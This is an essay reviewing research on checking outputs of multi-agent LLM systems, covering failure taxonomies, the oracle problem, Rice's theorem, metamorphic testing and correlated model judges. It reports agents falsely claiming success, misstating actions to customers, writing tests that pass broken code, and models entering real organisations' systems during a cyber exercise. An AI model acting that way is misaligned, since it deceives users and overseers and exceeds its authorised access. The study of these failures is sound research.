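# Checking the outputs of multi-agent LLM systems: why no universal method exists and what domain-specific checks have achieved

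## What is checked when several LLM agents produce an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting how it continues. An agent is an LLM with a role, a record of what has happened so far, and tools for actions such as running code, searching the web or editing files. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task by dividing it up, discussing it or reviewing each other's work. Developers build these systems for tasks that involve more information than a single model can take in at once, or that need several kinds of expertise. They use them to write software, answer research questions, solve mathematics problems and operate other programs. A person or program then has to decide whether the system's output is right, and often another part of the same system makes that decision.

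Most systems use one of four arrangements or a mix of them. In a pipeline, each agent passes its output to the next, as in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent splits up the task, assigns the parts to workers and collects the results, as in Magentic-One, a general-purpose system for web and file tasks. In a reviewer loop, an author and a critic pass a draft back and forth until the critic has no more objections. In a debate, several agents propose answers and argue until they converge. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *MAESTRO*, a test suite for multi-agent systems, and name the types planning, coordination, correction and debate.

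How the agents are arranged limits where their work can be checked. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) sorts checks by who or what performs them: the agent that did the work, a separate verifier, or a gate that blocks the work until it passes. A gate is only as good as the test it applies, and a debate may have no check beyond the agents' eventual agreement.

### Correct by what standard

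*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a request given to a team of agents: "Write me a two-player chess game playable in the terminal." That sentence is the requirements, the written statement of what the output must do. The intent is everything the user wants, including things the sentence doesn't mention, such as castling and en passant, and a game that refuses illegal moves, recognises checkmate and doesn't crash on a typing error. An output is correct if it fulfils the intent. Because the requirements only approximate the intent, a program can meet all the requirements and still be wrong.

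Testing the program also requires an oracle, a source that gives the correct result for a particular input. For legal moves in chess, the rulebook or any established chess program can serve as the oracle, because either one determines the full list for any position (20 moves for White's first turn). No oracle exists for whether the board is easy to read on a terminal screen.

The checker is whatever accepts or rejects the output: a compiler, a test suite, another model, a proof checker, a person. Approving a chess program whose bishops jump over pawns is a false acceptance. Turning down a sound program, say because a test expects a differently worded error message, is a false rejection. How much an approval is worth depends on both error rates, and also on how good the outputs were before anyone checked them. Suppose a share *p* of the outputs is right, and the checker approves a share *a*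 of the wrong ones and turns down a share *r* of the right ones. Then the share of wrong outputs among those it approves is

(1 − *p*)*a* / [(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *r*)].

If a team of agents gets one program in four right, and a decent checker catches 80% of the bad programs and passes 90% of the good ones, then 40% of the programs it approves are still wrong (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.225)).

Agents that write their own tests can also miss errors. When MetaGPT built a chess game, it tested the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king by putting each on the board and asserting that one particular move would succeed, such as knight from b1 to c3 or bishop from c1 to a3. In the excerpt that Cemri and colleagues print, no test checks whether the program rejects an illegal move for these pieces, so a program that accepted every move would pass all five. If the other pieces stood in their usual starting position,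 pawns would block four of the five moves, and the tests would require the program to accept illegal moves.

### Output, steps and reports

A person who asks the agents for a chess game wants to know whether the finished game works. People tend to confuse this with two other questions, whether each step was right and whether the agents did what they reported doing. In practice, the answer to one of the three is often yes when the answer to another is no.

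One kind of check examines the steps agents take to reach an answer. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to search 1,828 recorded runs of multi-agent systems for local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome. It found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs and in 75.2% of the failed ones. Failed tool calls and poorly chosen actions made up almost half of these errors. Agents corrected their own errors in 20.3% of cases and a supervising agent intervened in 9.8%, but another agent of equal rank repaired only 1.4%. Two people each reviewed 73 of the model's findings and both kept 64, though they also found errors it had missed. More than half of the runs come from the 2025 collection of Cemri and colleagues, so most of the evidence concerns old models.

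Errors like these may matter more than they seem to. Huang and colleagues restored failed runs to the point just before an error, replaced the faulty step with a corrected one and let the system continue. In four of seven set-ups, the share of these runs that then succeeded was 23 to 46 percentage points higher than in a replay without the correction. In the other three, the correction made no clear difference. The corrections came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is probably a better model than those doing the work, so part of the gain may be due to its greater ability.

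Whether the steps matter when the output is right depends on the task. They don't matter for a sound chess program, but an agent that refunds the correct sum without the required authorisation has failed, even though the customer's bank balance won't show it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined simulated customer-service runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes involved a broken rule, a false statement to the customer or a similar violation, as judged by GPT-5. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score, all by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

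The reverse also happens, when agents find the right answer but submit a wrong one. In one run that Cemri and colleagues describe, agents had to work out what a man spent on goats and cows at a market. They reached the correct total, $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left and submitted $5,500.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted how often agents reported success when the database showed otherwise. Of 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 616 (35.6%) ended in such a false report. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. False reports occurred in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could inspect the state of the device. This difference suggests that independent access to the facts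 discourages false reports, although one domain is weak evidence.

Advani studied single agents. In a team, another agent often reads a false report and works from it. In one run of HyperAgent, a team for software repairs, the editing agent reported a change to a file in the web framework Flask. The false report came to light when a test run failed because the change was missing. In another run, the execution agent remarked that its output was just an example, but the planning agent thanked it for the results and proceeded as though the tests had passed.

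### The Berkeley study of failed teams

Much of the later work on these questions builds on a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues. The seven open-source frameworks they examined failed in 41% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the system and the benchmark. To find out why, six experts read 150 traces, which are complete logs of runs and averaged over 15,000 lines each. They noted whatever went wrong, without a list of expected failures. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in three rounds, revising the failure definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This process produced a taxonomy of 14 failure modes.

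The full collection holds 1,642 traces from MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus, which worked on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the collection, so the kappa of 0.88 does not apply to these labels; it measures agreement among people who had just debated the definitions with each other. The kappa between o1 and the experts was 0.77, and o1 missed about a quarter of the failures the experts had marked. The public file holds 1,242 traces, the number given in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026). The difference of 400 happens to equal the number of runs on open-weight models.

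| Group | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | Ignores a constraint or requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | Acts outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Does finished work again | 15.7% |
| | Loss of history | Drops earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of stopping conditions | Fails to recognise the end of the task | 12.4% |
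| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | Starts over without cause | 2.2% |
| | No request for clarification | Guesses instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Drifts to another objective | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | Keeps back what others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | Disregards another agent's contribution | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | Reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
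| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Stops before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Skips all or part of the check | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Checks, and reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

The 14 shares in the table add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures found, not of the runs. Incorrect verification, for example, made up 9.1% of those failures. Given o1's error rate, differences of a point or two between modes mean little. Verification failures are the smallest of the three groups, at 23.5%, although Meiklejohn calls them the largest. In one sense 23.5% is too low, because every wrong output, whatever its origin, also got past any check the system had.

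ChatDev, like MetaGPT, simulates a software company, with separate phases for code review and testing. It produced a chess program that compiled and went through review. No phase had checked the program against the rules of chess, so it still had bugs that appeared only when it ran and made it unusable. Many verifiers in the study were similarly superficial, checking whether the code compiled or whether stray TODO comments remained, even though their prompts asked for a thorough check. Explicit review phases still seem to have helped. With the same model on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev, although it did much better on the other two groups of failures.

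### Adding a checker to the team

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. They changed the prompts in one version and the arrangement of the agents in another, with the following results (percentage of tasks solved):

| Version | AG2 with GPT-4, GSM-Plus | AG2 with GPT-4o, GSM-Plus | ChatDev, ProgramDev-v0 | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.75 | 84.25 | 25.0 | 89.6 |
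| Improved prompts | 89.75 | 89.00 | 34.4 | 90.3 |
| New arrangement | 85.50 | 88.83 | 40.6 | 91.5 |

A team of agents built with the AG2 toolkit worked through 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM-Plus collection six times. In the new arrangement, one agent reasoned, one wrote and ran code, and a dedicated verifier compared their solutions and was the only agent that could end the conversation. The gain over the original arrangement was statistically significant with GPT-4o (p = 0.03) but not with GPT-4 (p = 0.4). An improved prompt, which among other things told the existing agents to verify their solution step by step, did about as well as the new arrangement with GPT-4o and clearly better with GPT-4. The new arrangement also changed how the agents divided the work, so even the GPT-4o gain cannot be attributed to the verifier alone.

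The original ChatDev runs through its phases in a fixed order. The altered version added a loop that could send work back, and it stopped only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the reviews were satisfied, or when it reached a cap on the number of rounds. On ProgramDev-v0, a set of 32 tasks that includes the chess game and a body-mass calculator, the share of working programs rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. That is 13 programs instead of 8, a difference that chance alone could produce, and 19 programs still failed. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, the baseline left little room for improvement.

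### Newer models and the same taxonomy

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main models in the Berkeley study, are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody should take its failure rates as a description of current systems. The taxonomy has aged better. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied it to agents that had to find the cause of faults in cloud software from logs and alerts. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of the failed runs of Gemini-3-Flash and in 14% of its successful ones. For Kimi-K2 the figures were 83% and 43%, for GPT-OSS-120B 94% and 50%. (The overall shares that Jha and colleagues list for the 14 modes repeat the 2025 numbers and are not a second measurement.)

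These were single agents checking their own diagnoses, so I would apply the result to teams with some caution. Part of the gap also follows from the definition, because an agent that closes a case with a wrong diagnosis has almost necessarily approved something wrong. I would therefore not read the 66% as the rate at which bad checking causes failure.

In 14% to 50% of the successful runs, the check was faulty but the answer was still right. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) describe the same 310 runs in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench* and list incorrect verification among both the fatal and the recoverable flaws. They recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as an alert that has cleared, rather than letting the agent decide when to stop.

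Which failures are most common depends on how the agents are arranged. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) covers more than 1,600 failed runs in which agents could consult stronger models. The most common errors were incorrect verification and ignoring another agent's input, and the latter had made up only 1.9% of failures in 2025. In the forecasting experiments of *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a pipeline produced a confident probability although no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance, while mutual criticism led agents to drop a correct minority view. These are individual cases, but they fit what one would expect, since a pipeline offers few chances to recheck earlier work and a debate puts pressure on dissenters.

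The failures discussed so far appear in benchmark runs. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies a system in daily operation, where the failures of interest triggered no alarm and were discovered hours to months later. A fixed list of failures also handles domain-specific errors poorly, such as a programming agent committing to a greedy strategy when the problem requires dynamic programming. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) used a program to derive a separate list of failures from the traces of each of six domains. On average, two of these lists shared only 14% of their combined entries. If failures differ this much between domains, it is less surprising that the 2025 study already doubted whether a universal checking mechanism was achievable.

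## Why no checking method works for every task

Cemri and colleagues write in an appendix to the Berkeley study that generated unit tests help with software, but that "creating a universal verification mechanism remains challenging". Even experts struggle to cover every edge case of a program, and the evidence used to check outputs differs between domains: test coverage for code, certified data for factual questions, and symbolic checks for reasoning.

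The study claims only that a universal checking mechanism remains challenging to build, not that none can exist. Its data show that the same set-up checks some tasks worse than others. Teams built with the AG2 toolkit had 0.37 verification failures per run on school mathematics, 0.60 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.67 on olympiad problems. The paper attributes all three figures to GPT-4o, but its inventory of runs lists other models for the first two sets, so the model may explain part of the difference. An argument that no universal mechanism can exist has to come from elsewhere, and it depends a good deal on what "universal" means.

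### What a universal mechanism would have to do

Let *t* be a task as someone has written it down, and *o* an output. A universal mechanism is one procedure *V*, fixed before anyone knows which task will come, such that for every task and every output

*V*(*t*, *o*) = accept if and only if *o* is correct for *t*.

The checking method must work without added tests, reference answers or rules specific to the task or its field. As before, "correct" means that the output fulfils the intent.

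The "if and only if" combines two requirements, soundness and completeness, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines separately. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Neither property is enough alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The definitions compare an oracle with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that, according to the survey, nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. An ordinary oracle may also give no verdict on some inputs, but a universal mechanism must give one on every input.

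The crash detector is probably the closest thing in daily use to a universal checking method. Barr and colleagues class it as an implicit oracle, which needs no specification or domain knowledge and works on nearly every program. It finds many faults. In one study they cite, 60% of the web applications had anomalies and execution failures. But the detector isn't sound, because a chess program that lets bishops jump over pawns can run without crashing. It isn't complete either, because some programs are supposed to crash, such as those testers write to provoke crashes.

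### One report, two worlds

A customer asks for a refund, and an agent replies that it was issued. The payment provider may have sent the money, or the request may have timed out without the agent noticing. The task and the output are the same in both cases, so *V* receives the same input and returns the same verdict. Accepting is wrong if the request timed out, and rejecting is wrong if the money was sent. Anyone who reads only the agent's closing message faces this problem with the false reports of success that Advani counted in customer-service runs.

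Adding randomness to the checker *V* does not solve the problem. Suppose *V* accepts the message with probability *q*. It then errs with probability 1 − *q* if the refund went out and with probability *q* if it didn't, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever *q* is. Barr and colleagues also define a probabilistic oracle, which only needs to be right noticeably more than half the time, since repeated sampling can then produce any desired confidence. Repeated sampling doesn't help here, because *q* would have to be above one half for *V* to be usually right when the refund went out, and below one half for it to be usually right when it didn't.

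Such a checker can still look respectable, because one that approves every message is right exactly as often as the agents are.

Additional reviewers may catch ordinary defects, but if they all work from the same requirements and the same assumptions about the environment, they bring no new evidence that either is right. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about software written by agents.

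The argument applies only to tasks where correctness depends on something outside the task and the output. It doesn't cover arithmetic, for example, because a checker can confirm that 17 × 23 is 391 without consulting any outside record. The argument also requires that an agent could write the same message whether or not it issued the refund. This is possible because a language model can invent a transaction number. Some agents that never issued the refund will write differently, perhaps leaving out the number, and a checker could learn to use that difference. But a single pair of identical messages is enough to rule out a procedure that is never wrong.

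The assumption most open to challenge is that the checker sees only two texts. If it can also query the payment provider, it can find out whether the refund was made. The usual reply is that the right evidence depends on the domain, so someone has to know what to check for each kind of task. For a refund, the provider's ledger is much better evidence than the shop's own database if the same agent wrote the database entry. A chess program needs test games checked against the rules, and a claim about a drug needs a clinical trial.

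This reply is only half convincing. It shows that a checker needs domain knowledge, but not that a single system couldn't hold that knowledge for a great many domains. A smaller set of cases remains in which no obtainable evidence distinguishes the two worlds, such as a forecast for next year or an account of an unrecorded conversation. The checker may also be unable to find out the intent itself. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a person who recognises the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Until then, no query could find the rule because no document contains it.

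### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem rules out a universal checker for software, even though the checker can read the whole program. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, worked with sets of numbers that programs list, but the result is better known in a more general form. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. For example, it is easy to check whether a program contains the word *while*, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts every list correctly.

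The sorting example shows why. Suppose someone owned a checker that could tell, for any program at all, whether it sorts every list correctly. Take an arbitrary program *Q* and build from it a new program *P* that does the following with a list of *n* items:

1. Run *Q* for *n* steps.
2. If *Q* has stopped by then, return an empty list, which is wrong.
3. If *Q* is still running, abandon it and sort the list properly.

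Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program sorts every list correctly. For any program *Q*, we could write a program *P* that runs *Q* for one step per item in its input list, then returns a wrong answer if *Q* has stopped and the sorted list otherwise. *P* sorts every list if *Q* runs forever, but if *Q* stops after a million steps, *P* fails on every list of a million items or more. We could therefore use the checker on *P* to determine whether *Q* ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

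Requiring programs to finish doesn't help, because *P* always does. Rice showed the same for functions that are defined on every input, and noted that narrowing the class further to primitive recursive functions doesn't help either. Tests don't settle the matter, because a tester who stops at 999,999 items will find nothing wrong with *P*. The construction uses only one task, "write a program that sorts lists", so a universal checker would be impossible even without the variety of tasks that people tend to give as the reason.

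One objection is that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with finitely many states must eventually stop or repeat a state, so a checker could in principle run it until one of those happens. This is correct but useless in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

A much better objection is that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but not proofs about particular programs. Rice himself wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Nobody asks a team of agents for a program like *P*, and ordinary sorting programs can be proved correct. A checker can require the program's author to supply a proof, so that it only has to verify the steps. This checker is sound but incomplete, because it rejects some correct programs that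 come without a proof. That tradeoff makes sense for pacemaker software but probably not for a birthday website.

So the 1953 theorem rules out a checker that is never wrong and never declines to answer. It does not determine how often a good checker would have to decline on the programs that people and agents actually write, which is an empirical question.

The theorem also doesn't apply to prose, because a refund notice or a literature review has no computational behaviour. One could translate the task into a formal language and do the checking there, but the result would then depend on whether the translation was correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce what agents may do. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language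 for planning problems, had the right meaning. In the rest, even a flawless checker would have verified the plan against the wrong problem. The review gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, and models have improved quickly, so the percentages will become outdated, but this kind of checking will still depend on the translation.

### When nobody knows the right answer

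Even a checker that can run a program any number of times needs to know what the result should be. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Nobody would need such a program if the answer were already known. Much of the work that people now give to teams of agents, such as forecasting and analyzing new data sets, has the same problem.

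Testers call this the oracle problem and have mostly responded with partial substitutes. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 rely on a formal specification and 245 derive an oracle from other sources, such as documentation, an earlier version or the program's past behaviour. Another 76 use implicit signs such as crashes, and 56 deal with the lack of an automatic oracle.

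One old substitute is to have another team write a second program independently and compare the outputs, since any disagreement exposes a fault. This fails when both teams make the same mistake, and language models can also make the same mistakes as each other. Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester checks for a relation that must hold between the results of several runs, without needing to know the correct result of any run.

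Suppose a program *p* should compute the exponential function e^x, and the tester does not know the value of e^0.3 but knows that e^a · e^−a = 1 for every *a*. Then *p*(0.3) · *p*(−0.3) should equal 1, within rounding error. If the programmer used the approximation 1 + x + x²/2, the two runs return 1.345 and 0.745. Their product is 1.002, which differs from 1 by more than rounding error, so the tester detects the fault without having to look up the correct value, 1.34986.

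Now suppose the programmer misread the task and *p* computes 2^x. The product 2^0.3 · 2^−0.3 is also 1, as it is for every other value of *a*, so the program passes every test of this kind even though it is wrong everywhere except at zero. The stronger relation e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b doesn't help, because powers of 2 obey it as well. Catching the error takes a fact about e, for example that *p*(1) must be about 2.718. Each relation is a condition that a correct program must meet, but recognising when the conditions together guarantee correctness takes knowledge of exponentials.

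The relations need not involve arithmetic. Barr and colleagues describe tests that check whether a search engine's results are consistent between queries. For example, a search for pages matching either of two terms should not return fewer results than a search for one of them. A tester could check a research agent the same way without knowing which papers it should have found.

A tester who doesn't know the answer to a problem can sometimes still check a proposed one, so the oracle problem supports a more modest conclusion than it first seems to. For example, if an agent proposes two factors of a 300-digit number that nobody has factored, multiplying them shows whether they are right. The survey also dates from 2015, when testers mostly worked out metamorphic relations by hand and automating their discovery was the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing. A current language model can easily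 suggest relations for a familiar function, but they may be false, and people aren't reliable judges of that either. In a study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect regularities that a tool had inferred from a set of Java programs.

People are the last resort when every automatic oracle is inadequate, but they aren't a universal checker either. Their judgment is nearly sufficient for matters of taste. If the person who ordered a chess program finds the board hard to read, her opinion settles the matter for that order. But she can't tell from a message whether a refund arrived, and has to check the ledger like anyone else.

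### The 8-bit adder

Krentsel and colleagues' argument would be less persuasive if it also ruled out tasks that people clearly can check. They test it on an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and should output (x + y) mod 256. For 200 and 100, the correct output is 44, because 300 − 256 = 44. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs, and a computer can try them all in less than a second. If the circuit has no memory, so that its output depends only on the current pair, this check never accepts a faulty circuit or rejects a correct one.

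Trying every input and comparing each output with the rule stated in the requirements takes hardly any special knowledge. The same method works for any task with an exact, computable rule and few enough inputs, so a universal mechanism exists for that class of tasks.

Testing every possible input works for only a small class of tasks. A 64-bit adder does nearly the same task as an 8-bit adder, but it has 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take some 10^22 years, so engineers have to prove the larger circuit correct instead.

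Even for the small adder, the check covers only the sum. In the simplest design, adding 1 to 255 sends a carry through all eight positions one after another, and a device that reads the output too early gets a wrong number. A simulation with ideal, instantaneous gates will not show this error, how much power the circuit draws, whether it still works at 90 degrees, or what happens when a transistor fails. Krentsel and colleagues point out that each of these would require additions to the requirements and to the description of the environment, and that each addition could also be incomplete. An adder that passes all 65,536 tests may therefore still not meet the needs of the person who ordered it.

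### A general model that chooses its own checks

One objection is that the lack of a universal method hardly matters, because a capable language model could read each task, work out what evidence would settle it, and pick its tools accordingly. It could query the ledger for the refund, run the chess program, look for metamorphic relations where the answer is unknown, call a proof checker where a proof is feasible, and flag the cases it can't decide. It would sometimes err and sometimes abstain, so it would not be universal by the definition above, but it might be general enough in practice.

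The arguments so far don't rule out using a general model as the verifier. The ban on task-specific knowledge barely affects such a model, because it learned about payment systems and chess in training and nobody has to add that knowledge for each task. Rice's theorem is no obstacle to a checker that may decline to answer. The indistinguishability argument applies only where the checker can't get the evidence. The remaining question is how well such a verifier would work, and the evidence on that is indirect.

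Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound and complete, copes with large problems, preserves the meaning of people's requests and leaves the agent useful. They surveyed 38 mostly specialised systems and benchmarks, which is weak evidence about what a strong general model could do with all of the tools at once. They also report that catching bad steps may not produce good outcomes. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking 94% of the unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

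A general verifier has to predict what the responsible people would accept, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that past verdicts are not enough to settle such predictions. Two models could match every decision a company has ever made about refunds of up to $900 and still give different answers on the first one for $4,000. Humans who stand in for the company have the same problem, but they can ask the people responsible. A verifier that also asked at the right moments would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would no longer be automatic.

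A checker can also misread the evidence it has. Krentsel and colleagues describe an incident in which Claude models were practising attacks on a test network that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. In three of 141,006 reviewed runs, the models entered the production systems of three real organisations and continued to treat them as part of the exercise despite evidence that they were real. These models were attacking systems rather than checking outputs, and three runs are very few, although most of the others presumably never offered the chance to make this mistake. Still, the incident shows that a general model with tools can be in a position to tell a real system from a test one and get it wrong.

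Direct evidence that a verifier is "universal enough" would require a fairly demanding trial. The tasks should include fields for which the verifier's developers had prepared nothing, and the results should give false acceptances, false rejections and abstentions for each field separately, since a good average can hide a field where the verifier is useless. To conclude with 95% confidence that a verifier approves fewer than 1% of the wrong outputs in one field, testers would have to give it 299 independent wrong outputs and find that it approves none. Testing twenty fields this way would take about 6,000 wrong outputs. Some of the outputs should come from agents that have had many attempts at getting past this particular verifier, because repeated attempts select for the errors it misses. Wherever a specialised check exists, the verifier should do about as well as that check.

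The organisers of such a trial must know which outputs are wrong, so they will draw on fields where some other check already works, and those fields need a general verifier least. Delayed answers could help, such as forecasts that come due, experiments that someone runs afterwards, or refunds that do or don't appear in the month's accounts. If a verifier's judgements were recorded before the answers were known and proved right across many such fields, it would be reasonable to trust it somewhat beyond them. That trust would still be an extrapolation for a literature review or a piece of strategic advice, where the answer may never arrive.

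## What agreement between answers shows

When nobody can look up the right answer, developers often collect several answers and see whether they match. Self-consistency means sampling one model several times on the same question and taking its most frequent answer. Cross-model consensus takes the most frequent answer among different models. In a panel, several models each judge an output, and the majority verdict decides. In all three methods, the models never see each other's answers, unlike in a debate, where agents can persuade each other to accept an error.

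Voting often improves accuracy. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-consistency added 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it. But anyone who uses agreement as a check also needs to know how often the agreed answer is wrong.

### Condorcet's argument and its premise

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and they err independently. Then a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With three voters who are each right 90% of the time, the majority fails only if at least two err at once, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If each voter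 is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a right majority only 35% of the time.

Patel and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents. If each agent errs in 5% of cases, a majority of five errs in about 0.1%. They state that this assumes independent errors, and they justify the assumption on the grounds that the calls use different random seeds and sampling temperatures, which vary the replies.

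That justification is weak because repeated samples from one model, though independent, come from the same distribution. The vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, the majority of 51 samples will be wrong about 93% of the time. The condition for Condorcet's theorem therefore has to hold for each question. A model that is right 95% of the time over a whole test can still be wrong nearly every time on a few questions, and voting makes those errors look more certain without correcting them.

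### Two checkers and one false claim

A different model may have different blind spots, so it might catch what the first one missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often it doesn't. They use the term false agreement for cases in which two checkers accept the same false claim. Let *p*1 and *p*2 be the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both checkers fail on exactly the same claims. The rate of false agreement is

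*p*1·*p*2 + ρ·√(*p*1(1 − *p*1)·*p*2(1 − *p*2)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. Two independent checkers that each accept 10% of false claims will both accept 1% of them. At ρ = 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6 percentage points, so both checkers accept 4.6% of false claims. The second checker then rejects only 54% of the false claims that the first accepts, compared with 90% if they were independent.

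Reducing ρ from 0.4 to 0.3 would lower the rate from 4.6% to 3.7%. Halving both error rates would lower it to 2.2% with ρ still at 0.4. So a more accurate second checker can lower the rate more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first checker's.

This matters for the common advice to pair models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested that advice with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged claims from five datasets. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the mean error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across all pairs and datasets, false agreement ranged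 from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the two models.

The models gave quick verdicts on fixed claims without reasoning first. Errors may overlap more when one model checks another's text, as happens in a team of agents, but the experiment did not test this.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

For larger panels there is a formula from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples whose members resemble each other. If *k* judges have a mean pairwise error correlation of φ, averaging their verdicts removes as much random error as averaging those of

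*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With φ = 0 every judge counts fully, and with φ = 1 the whole panel is worth one vote. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ and never passes it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The mean correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five judges were worth 1.96 votes, and adding more judges with the same mean correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

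The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right on about 94%. The real judges did worse because they made errors on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their votes were independent. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%).

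Disagreement among the people who labeled the items can't explain most of the result. Where 100 people split almost evenly, a "wrong" verdict may only have matched the slightly smaller group, and nine models that give that verdict together look more correlated than they are. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed, it was worth 1.99.

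Kohli tried several remedies, with little success. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different developers. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

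The best single judge scored 71.8%, practically the same as the panel, and on three other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. A panel is therefore a reasonable but expensive way to guard against choosing a poor judge.

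The models in this panel are old by late 2026, and a new panel would have a different φ, though not necessarily a lower one. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work in which error correlations rose as models became more capable.

### Confident agreement on wrong answers

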